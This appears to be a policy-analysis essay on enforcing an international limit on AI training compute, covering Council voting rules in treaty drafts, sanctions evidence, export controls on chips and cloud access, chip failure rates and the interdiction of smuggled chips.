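Scher and colleagues also based their surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they changed the voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to block it. Their proposal requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China must both agree. The same two governments decide whether a violation has occurred.

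| Step in the MIRI draft | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the complaint | Accused state | 36 hours |
| Explain the suspicious activity | Accused state | 5 days |
| Approve a surprise inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Open the site | Host state | 24 hours after approval |
| Find that a violation occurred | Executive Council | None |

After finding a violation, the Council may require more monitoring, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The draft does not require an accused Council member to step aside. If American inspectors caught a Chinese firm, China could presumably refuse both the inspection and the finding, and the United States could do the same if the roles were reversed. The deadlines apply mostly to the accused's paperwork, so the Council can deliberate for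 as long as it likes.

Any party may take Protective Actions without a prior Council vote if there is credible evidence that a state or private actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions may include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

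A state that acts must also publish a statement, either at the time or as soon as security permits, that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes responses that escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. The draft does not indicate how long a state must wait at one step before moving to the next.

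The Council reviews each action afterwards. If that review also requires consensus, the United States and China could each block criticism of their own strikes, just as they could block findings about their own training runs. A smaller party could do neither. The draft acknowledges that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Quick rulings are meant to persuade states to wait, but that seems unlikely to work when the Council can deadlock before anyone has inspected the site.

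### Other ways to assign the decision

*Article III* of a separate draft, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids the two-country veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority, so a permanent member could lose a vote about its own conduct, but the vote would not force it to obey. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* of the same draft allows the council to escalate its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but that permanent member could veto enforcement in the Security Council.

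*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, gives national regulators a larger role. They could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. These powers would let a regulator act against a company without waiting for diplomats. Under the plan, the regulator would be independent enough to do so even against its own government's wishes.

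A published red-teaming exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses, questioned whether this could work in China. Regulators there answer to the Communist Party and the ministries, while local officials benefit from the growth and prestige that an AI laboratory brings. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The exercise therefore recommended competent regulators and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear sector, where the IAEA inspects alongside national agencies. It also criticised the plan for leaving violations by states to a later phase. An American regulator would face a similar problem if the president wanted the run to continue and could dismiss her.

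### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments can make fewer mistakes by waiting for better evidence, but a real violator gains from the wait. How sure they need to be depends on what the response would cost if they were wrong. Let q be the probability that the accusation is true, D the harm from letting a real violation continue while inspectors check, and W the harm from acting against an innocent party. If the response would fully prevent D, acting at once does less expected harm than waiting when

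q > W/(W + D)

If D is 100 in arbitrary units and a wrongful pause does 1 unit of harm, governments should pause the site once q exceeds about 1%. If a wrongful military strike does 300 units of harm, they should wait until q exceeds 75% before striking. The site in the earlier example that failed a single test had a 16% chance of being guilty, which would justify a pause but is far too low to justify a strike.

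This is the main argument for starting with reversible steps. Governments could cap a site's power, hold back its next chip delivery, or order the operator to save its work and stop training while inspectors examine the records. If the example cluster's $3 billion of chips last five years, a mistaken 14-day stop wastes about $23 million of their value. An international fund could repay that, and the operator could resume training from its saved copy.

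The MIRI draft provides for orders to pause training, and it allows its Technical Body to tighten the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the Council objects. The draft does not apply the same rule to violations, where acting before a vote would probably be more useful.

Reversible steps are less helpful at a hidden site, because inspectors cannot cut the power there and a warning may prompt the violator to move the chips. A government could also abuse these steps by accusing a rival again and again to keep its data centres idle, so the rules would need to limit repeated complaints and penalise accusers for baseless ones.

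Somebody also has to decide when a pause ends. If it expires unless the Council renews it, a guilty member with a veto can block the renewal and carry on training. If it continues until the Council lifts it, an accuser with a veto can keep an innocent site closed indefinitely. Negotiators could avoid both vetoes by ending the pause once the site passes a technical test, such as a successful rerun of its recorded work, and letting the inspectors certify the result. The inspectors would then come under the kind of pressure that led American presidents to keep certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

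## Economic sanctions agreed in advance

An order to pause training works only if the operator obeys it or someone else can cut the power. If the operator refuses and its own government protects it, other governments can impose economic sanctions, which restrict trade or finance with a target to make it change its behaviour. Sanctions don't require access to the site, but they stop a training run only if the violator decides that continuing isn't worth the loss.

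### How sanctions reach a violator

An asset freeze bars banks and anyone else holding the property of a named person or company from letting the owner use it. The owner still owns the property but cannot withdraw, sell or transfer it. In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency, so a freeze can take effect the same day the president orders it. The European Union needs the unanimous agreement of its member governments to impose a freeze.

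Governments can also exclude a violator's banks from payment systems. Banks send most international payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, and settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks. A bank that loses access to both can still lend at home, but foreign suppliers will struggle to accept payments from it. In March 2022, the European Union gave SWIFT ten days to disconnect seven Russian banks.

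A narrower measure bans citizens from investing in or trading with named firms. In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, days before its planned stock market launch. The ban took effect immediately but delayed the launch by only about two weeks, and SenseTime raised about $740 million without American investors.

Trade sanctions restrict a country's imports or exports, but targets often find other partners. China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from about 26% in 2021 to close to 75% in early 2023, according to figures cited in *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent this by penalising outsiders who deal with the target. A foreign bank might have to choose between the violator's business and access to dollars. American penalties can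 be severe enough to make that choice easy. The French bank BNP Paribas, for example, paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for processing payments for countries under US sanctions.

Of the people an AI developer depends on, its investors and foreign customers are usually the most exposed to sanctions. Investors with property in New York or London have a lot to lose from an asset freeze, and a ban on paying for the developer's models could cut its foreign revenue within a billing cycle. Its electricity supplier is much harder to influence. Secondary sanctions could cut off a power company's foreign loans and spare parts, but the company will probably obey its own government, and it also supplies homes and hospitals.

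Financial pressure also comes late, because the developer has spent most of the money before training starts. Electricity for the example cluster's 100-megawatt site costs about $19 million for 100 days (240 million kilowatt-hours at 8 cents each), which is less than 1% of the $3 billion price of its chips. Wages and repairs add to this, but a government that wants the model can easily pay these costs in its own currency. A developer that rents its chips from a foreign company is more vulnerable, since a ban on dealing with the developer would require that company to cut off its access to them.

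### What the success rates measure

Researchers disagree widely about how often sanctions work, mostly because they count different things.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 174 sanctions episodes, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly achieved, with a real contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 episodes, 1914–1990 | Target concedes a political demand without the use of force | 4% |
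| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gives in, wholly or partly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The same 1,412 | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% |

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least 3 on both. They split some episodes by target or phase, which produced 204 observations. Half of the attempts at modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded, compared with only about 30% of attempts to weaken a rival's military or force another major change of policy.

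Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the same study. He attributed 18 of them to force, found no evidence of the demanded concession in eight, excluded six because they were not economic sanctions, and judged three indeterminate, which left five. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, answered him in *International Security*, and he replied with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

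Much of this dispute is about whether sanctions deserve credit when governments also threaten or use force. Hufbauer and colleagues' figures on attempts to weaken a rival's military, perhaps the closest category to a compute limit, allow a rough test. Nine of the 29 attempts succeeded, but seven of those nine also involved military or covert action, or the threat of force. Of the 15 attempts without such measures, two (13%) succeeded. The sample is very small, but it suggests that Pape is closer to the truth about sanctions used alone.

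Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, count cases without a known outcome as failures in the rates above. Without those cases, the rates rise to 38% and 56%. Almost half of their cases are trade disputes, which Pape excludes because bargaining over a tariff reveals little about whether a state would give up an important political goal. Their coders often disagreed about how well each side had done, but usually agreed on which side had done better.

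### Threats and the states they deter

Counting only imposed sanctions leaves out the targets that give in to a threat. Of the 576 successes that Morgan and colleagues count under their broad definition, 262 came after a threat and before any sanctions. A government that would yield to sanctions has good reason to yield to a believable threat of them, so governments tend to face sanctions only when they have already decided to endure them.

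Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found this pattern in nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against would-be nuclear states more credible. Since then, American sanctions have generally failed to stop programmes already under way, but Miller argues that the threat has deterred many states from starting one. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so in the decades since.

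The spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other causes may explain part of that decline. But Miller's statistics show that states depending more on the United States were less likely to seek the bomb, and his explanation fits this pattern better than a general loss of interest does. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had begun, though both relied on American military protection as well as trade, so they had far more to lose than most targets of sanctions. A similar threat over compute might deter a Gulf state that needs American chips and protection, but it would have much less effect on a country that needs neither.

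### North Korea

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Five days after the test, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that banned trade in major weapons and luxury goods and froze assets linked to the weapons programmes. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017, and the Council took between eight and 82 days after each one to agree on tighter sanctions. By the end of 2017, the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil.

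The economic damage was large. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than four-fifths in 2018. In 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from most of the sanctions, but the United States wanted him to dismantle more, and the talks collapsed. North Korea kept its weapons, and outside estimates put its arsenal at about 50 warheads by 2025.

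An earlier financial measure had worked much faster. In September 2005, the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere dropped North Korean customers to protect their access to dollars. North Korea still tested its first nuclear weapon a year later. It shut down its reactor in 2007 after getting the money back, then resumed making plutonium in 2009.

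North Korea evaded the sanctions by smuggling and stealing cryptocurrency, among other methods. It also had help from Russia and China, which vetoed further sanctions in May 2022. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues call countries that help a sanctioned state "black knights". They found that sanctions episodes with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six years for those without one.

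The sanctions may have made the programme slower or smaller, but no one can observe how it would have gone without them. North Korea is also an unusually hard case, since its government already traded little with the countries threatening it and could make its population bear the hardship. The case is still a bad sign for stopping a training run, because the Council had more than a decade to increase the pressure, while a violator with the example cluster needs only 100 days to finish.

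### Why sanctions are too slow for the present run

Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average in Hufbauer and colleagues' study, long enough for sixteen consecutive 100-day training runs. Sanctions that succeeded in weakening a rival's military took an average of 6.2 years. Morgan and colleagues report an average of 2.4 years, with about half of their cases ending within a year. But their data include trade disputes and threats that never led to sanctions, and a case also ends if the side imposing the sanctions gives up.

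Some violators would probably stop sooner, especially private firms whose owners have money abroad. But a government planning its response can't count on this from a violator that has already ignored a clear threat. Felbermayr and colleagues similarly find that sanctions seldom make a state stop military operations it has begun, though the cost may discourage it or others from attacking again.

Sanctions can do more to hinder a developer's next training run than the one in progress. To build a larger cluster, the developer must raise billions of dollars and pay foreign suppliers, and by then it may have lost investors, customers and access to dollars, which other developers will notice. For the run in progress, governments need a response that acts on the chips or their power supply.

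### What to settle before a violation

The main reason to agree on sanctions in advance is to make the threat more believable. Suppose sanctions would cost a country with an annual output of $500 billion 3.3% of that output a year, the average in Hufbauer and colleagues' successful cases. Over five years, the loss L would be about $82 billion. Since sanctions come too late to take the model away, they deter a violator only if prL is greater than its gain, G, where p is the probability of detection and r is the probability of an effective response. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.2, the sanctions deter a government that values the model at less than $15 billion. If advance agreement raises r to 0.8, that figure rises to $59 billion.

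A published schedule tells a potential violator what will happen and when. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, threats work better when the threat and the demand are both precise. The abstract of *Replication Data for* an analysis of sanctions threats also reports that threats gain ground on imposed sanctions when uncertainty is lower and leaders face higher political costs at home for backing down. A schedule for compute might look like this:

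| Days after the order to stop | If inspectors certify that | Governments must |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator has not stopped | Freeze its foreign assets and those of its owners, and ban new investment |
| 4 | Training continues or the host state blocks entry | Ban payments for its models and cut off its banks |
| 14 | The host state is still protecting it | Impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks, insurers and builders that serve it |
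| Within 7 days of compliance | Training has stopped and the records are complete | Release the assets and lift the bans |

The intervals are illustrative. They are short because Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments with ambitious goals to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, as targets use slow escalation to find other suppliers and rally support at home. Starting with a freeze also limits the harm of a mistaken accusation, since governments can return the money. Even on this schedule, the example cluster would have completed 14% of its run before the last measures began.

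A treaty does not itself oblige a bank in Singapore or Frankfurt to block an account, and even snapback left enforcement to national authorities. Each party needs a domestic law that already names the measures and takes effect when the inspectors certify a violation. Otherwise every government has to draft rules during the crisis, and in the European Union one reluctant member could hold up the rest.

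The parties also need a shared list of targets, including the developer's subsidiaries, owners, banks and main customers. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe the trouble officials and businesses have coordinating sanctions that differ between countries. A company that is on the American list but not the Japanese one can move its business to Tokyo. Governments should publish the measures but keep the list confidential until they act, because an owner who sees his name on it will move his money. Because shell companies are cheap to create, governments would have to update the list often.

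The rules for lifting sanctions need as much care as the rules for imposing them, because a violator that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to stop. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief after a bargain, with clear legal guidance on what business companies may resume. He also suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. In a compute agreement, this would mean lifting sanctions on a country that hands over its chips, even if its human rights record is still in dispute.

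### Whether governments would keep the promise

Governments may sign such a schedule and then refuse to carry it out when their own companies start losing money. Good evidence supports this objection. Congress soon let the president waive many of the automatic sanctions that followed the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998, partly to protect farm exports. The United States also waived sanctions on European companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas. Another risk is that a new government may reject its predecessor's commitments. A reviewer in a roundtable by ISSF, an academic forum on international security, cites Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Iran agreement as an example.

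But governments have sometimes accepted heavy costs. Europe was the largest buyer of Russian oil before the invasion of Ukraine and gave up almost all of it afterward. However, its ban on seaborne crude took effect in December 2022, more than nine months after the invasion. Western governments had frozen about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days, at much less immediate cost to themselves. Governments seem to act much faster when sanctions cost them less, so a schedule should begin with freezes and investment bans and leave costly trade measures for later.

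Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions usually do little lasting harm to the countries imposing them, which makes a promise to impose them easier to keep. But the sanctioning countries are usually much larger than their targets. The median size ratio in Hufbauer and colleagues' cases is about 105 to 1, and no coalition would have nearly that advantage over the United States or China.

Compensation could help where the costs of sanctions fall on a few states or companies. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a country with special economic problems caused by UN sanctions consult the Security Council, but it doesn't guarantee any money. A compute agreement could set up its own fund, paid into in advance, to compensate companies that lose contracts and small states that depend on trade with the violator. This would make enforcing the schedule less costly for governments. The parties could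 also leave deposits with the fund and forfeit them if they missed a deadline or issued an unauthorised waiver, which would discourage them from ignoring the schedule.

Deposits of this kind seem untested in arms control, and a government could refuse to top one up after losing it. They would work best for medium-sized commitments, such as making a bank drop a profitable customer. A government that believed sanctions would cause a recession would probably forfeit the deposit.

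## Cutting off chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud access

A supply cutoff denies a violator computing power directly, whereas sanctions make it harder to pay for. Suppliers refuse to provide new chips, the machines and parts for making them, software support, or time on rented chips. Governments can organise this more easily in AI than in most industries because one to three companies dominate several stages of production. But most kinds of cutoff don't affect the chips a violator already has, which are usually the ones it uses for a forbidden training run.

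### Companies that could refuse service

The last column gives rough estimates of how long a violator could carry on before a refusal affected it.

| What suppliers withhold | Who must act | Main legal basis today | When the violator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | ASML | Dutch export licences, US export rules | A year or more |
| Servicing and spare parts for chipmaking machines | ASML, American and Japanese toolmakers | National export licences | Weeks to months |
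| Chip fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwanese export law, US export rules | At the next delivery, or after three months or more if only new orders stop |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korean and US export law | When its chipmakers' stocks run out |
| Software updates for AI chips | Nvidia and other designers | US export rules | Months |
| Rented computing | The data centre's owner | Law of the host country, US licence conditions | Minutes |

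The United States has the broadest legal power over these companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require licences for exports, for resale abroad and for transfers within a foreign country. The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In December 2024 it extended that claim to more goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

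Sometimes only an ally can block a sale. During Donald Trump's first term, one of ASML's most advanced machines was bound for China, but it contained too little American technology for the United States to stop the sale. American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. This account comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, which uses it to argue that persuading allies works better than giving them orders.

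Refusing to sell new lithography machines takes the longest to have an effect, because a factory can run its existing ones for years. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts works sooner. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Within about a week, American toolmakers were pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory-chip maker, and ASML had told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, the research firm TechInsights found a new, very advanced Yangtze Memory chip in a consumer drive, so the restrictions had evidently not stopped the company from making advanced chips.

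Cutting off software is less effective, because a training cluster can keep running the version it already has and needs updates mainly when something breaks. Chip designers depend more heavily on their software suppliers, because three companies sell most of the world's chip-design software. The United States stopped those companies from supplying China in late May 2025 and lifted the ban about six weeks later during trade talks, too soon to learn how much damage a longer ban would do.

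TSMC's packaging lines may be the best place to stop new AI chips, because packaging joins a processor to its memory, without which it is little use for training. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to these lines of comparable scale or yield. But it is hard to know who will use a chip. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. American rules now require a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the government has approved or authorised their designer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes quotas on chip production, which would leave fewer chips to divert.

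A violator could hardly build its own supply chain in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to hide and will remain so for some years. If algorithms improve enough that simpler chips suffice, smaller factories could make them, but these would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre.

### Installed chips keep running

A cutoff stops new chips from arriving, but the violator can keep training on the chips it already has. If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. At an illustrative annual failure rate of 9%, half of the chips still work after about seven years.

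A measured failure rate is almost the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of Meta's training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and their memory caused 72. These 220 failures are equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. Permanent losses were probably lower, since some chips work again after a restart or repair. If only a third of the failures were permanent, half of the stock would still work after about 23 years. But chips may fail more often as they age, and Meta's figures cover less than two months.

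| Annual failure rate | Still working after 1 year | Still working after 5 years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 3 years |

At a failure rate of 9% a year, the example cluster would lose about 2,500 chips during a 100-day run. If the operator had no spares and worked around each failure, the run would finish a little over a day late. Broken pumps, power supplies and network equipment would delay the run further, but many companies make those parts.

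Better algorithms would more than make up for chip failures. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year and 91% of the chips survive, the remaining stock can achieve about 2.7 times as much as the year before. A country in that position still falls behind under today's export controls, because its rivals keep buying chips. But under a compute limit its rivals have stopped scaling up, so the violator only needs enough chips to cross the threshold.

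Cutting off deliveries works best before a cluster is complete. If a violator has installed only 10,000 of the 100,000 chips it planned to use, stopping the rest stretches a 100-day training run to nearly three years.

### Ending access to rented chips

A data centre's owner can cut off rented chips within minutes by closing the customer's account and stopping its jobs. The owner may also hold the saved copies of the unfinished model, though a careful customer will have downloaded some. Chinese developers rent a great deal of computing abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). By contrast, at a failure rate of 9% a year, it would take three years for a quarter of a country's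 own chips to fail.

Someone still has to order the owner to act, and a data centre in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law. The United States can put pressure on it mainly because it needs more chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule that uses this leverage. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence.

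The rule also restricts remote access anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. On the assumptions used for the example cluster, 750 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. A customer could therefore break a limit as strict as MIRI's without the chip supplier needing a licence.

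The timetable is also too slow for an emergency. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November, and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In 90 days, the example cluster would complete nine-tenths of its run. The threat of restrictions may persuade a company that wants to expand, but one that already has enough chips could ignore it. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, so inspectors would have to verify any customer's claim to this exemption.

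The legal basis for cutting off cloud access is also uncertain. Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. A provider with a valuable customer could use this history to challenge an order. Nvidia says it would support a law explicitly authorizing the rules, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

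Customers also had time to prepare. Before the rule appeared, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Each member of a compute agreement would need a faster power already in its law. That law could require providers to keep records of who owns each large customer, and to suspend a named account on the day inspectors report credible evidence of forbidden training. Providers could keep the customer's files and restore access if the accusation proved wrong.

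### The export control bills in Congress

The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce officials had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not place the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A listing can take effect almost at once, so most of the delay came before the decision.

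Many members of Congress want to give the executive branch less discretion. The Senate version of the annual defence bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and a bill on tracking chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can review arms sales. A revised text would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

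The MATCH Act would give American diplomats a deadline to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls on chipmaking equipment, after which Commerce would have to restrict foreign companies' equipment itself. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version allows 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. Commerce could act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security. The restrictions would cover new machines as well as repairs, software updates and technical services at designated Chinese factories. The House version allows 240 days, according to Amuse on X. Under either version, the process could take 240 days, which is long enough to complete two consecutive 100-day training runs.

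The House passed its defence bill in July, and on 3 December 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating the final text. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes one advocate of AI safety rules who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. Its foreign minister said so publicly in Beijing on 25 November, and its trade minister says that if the bill passes, the government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Under a compute agreement, the Netherlands would be expected to accept similar losses, although the Dutch might object less to cutting off a violator under rules they had helped write.

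### How far earlier controls slowed China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls are the best evidence of how a long cutoff affects a great power, although the United States has aimed to keep China behind rather than to stop it from training. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than funding. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls may explain only part of this gap, because American companies also had a head start and more capital. A seven-month delay may be useful in a commercial race, but it would not enforce a ban on training.

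Some chips have also got past the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally go to China. If he is right, the controls failed to keep these chips from Chinese developers, though they still relied on American hardware.

Estimates of China's own production vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's speed, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s, more than enough to fill the example cluster.

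It would also more than replace the chips that fail. At a 9% annual failure rate, China would lose about 100,000 of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it each year. If these figures are roughly right, China's stock would keep growing even under a complete foreign cutoff, but more slowly.

A shortage of memory could still prevent this. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued in 2025 that Huawei relied on stockpiles of foreign high-bandwidth memory and that its chip output would be limited once these ran out. Cutting off memory might therefore work better than cutting off finished chips, until Chinese companies can make enough memory themselves.

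China has meanwhile stocked up on chipmaking machines, because partial controls gave buyers a reason to stockpile and time to do it. Amuse on X cites a congressional investigation which found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

### Whether using the leverage destroys it

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead in AI chips is worth defending even if some chips get through. If China's best developers still smuggle or rent American chips, Chinese substitutes are presumably not good enough yet, so tighter enforcement could still hurt them. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents the main counterargument, that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve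 its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated this argument to Congress in December. ASML's finance chief similarly warns that the MATCH Act would speed up China's work on competing machines.

That work has made some progress. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, but the machine had not yet produced working chips. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, so some of this would have happened without the controls. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy local chips that were worse than Nvidia's. The controls probably slowed Chinese AI in the short run, and they will probably leave the United States with less to withhold later.

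Threatening a cutoff deters a state only if it still has access to lose. China already cannot legally buy the best American chips, so a threat to refuse them adds almost nothing to what it would expect to lose by violating a compute agreement. The MIRI draft would restore some of this leverage by normally approving chip purchases for members in good standing, but every chip sold adds to a stock that a later cutoff cannot take away. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200, the main chip involved. The approved chips could have filled more than eight clusters the size of the example.

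Renting out computing would avoid much of this problem, because the supplier keeps the chips and can cut off access at once. An agreement could offer members generous access to monitored data centres abroad instead of large chip deliveries. China might well decline such an offer. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government that wary of American suppliers is unlikely to let its leading developers depend on foreign data centres.

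Governments also weaken the threat of a cutoff when they trade it for unrelated concessions. In November 2025, as part of a deal that included Chinese concessions on rare earths, the United States suspended for one year a rule extending its export controls to companies owned by blacklisted ones. A violator that expects a similar bargain will take the threat less seriously. Negotiators could reduce this risk by putting cutoffs for compute violations in a separate law that lifts them only when inspectors certify compliance.

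The leverage is likely to last longer against a small state with no chip industry, because building one would take many years and require machines from the same few suppliers. Such a state can still stockpile chips, and a cutoff cannot recover those already delivered. Suppliers should therefore hold back deliveries as soon as inspectors raise a serious doubt about compliance.

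## Seizing smuggled chips

A supplier will hold back a delivery only if it suspects the buyer. Smugglers therefore order chips in the name of a customer who looks legitimate, then send them on to the real buyer. Governments can still stop the chips by interdiction, which means seizing goods on their way to the buyer. This can prevent a forbidden training run instead of punishing it afterward. But officers have to know which shipments to search, and they need the legal authority to search them wherever they are.

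### From a tip to forfeiture

An interdiction usually starts with a tip from someone in the trade or a suspicious order, such as one for far more servers than the buyer's data centre could power. The Daily Signal describes an American criminal complaint against three people who allegedly tried to order 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the names of companies in Thailand. Prosecutors say the servers were meant for China. Nvidia and Super Micro, an American server maker, alerted federal law enforcement, and by February 2024 the purchases appeared to have fallen through. Of the 750 servers, 600 contained restricted chips, or about 4,800 chips at the usual eight per server.

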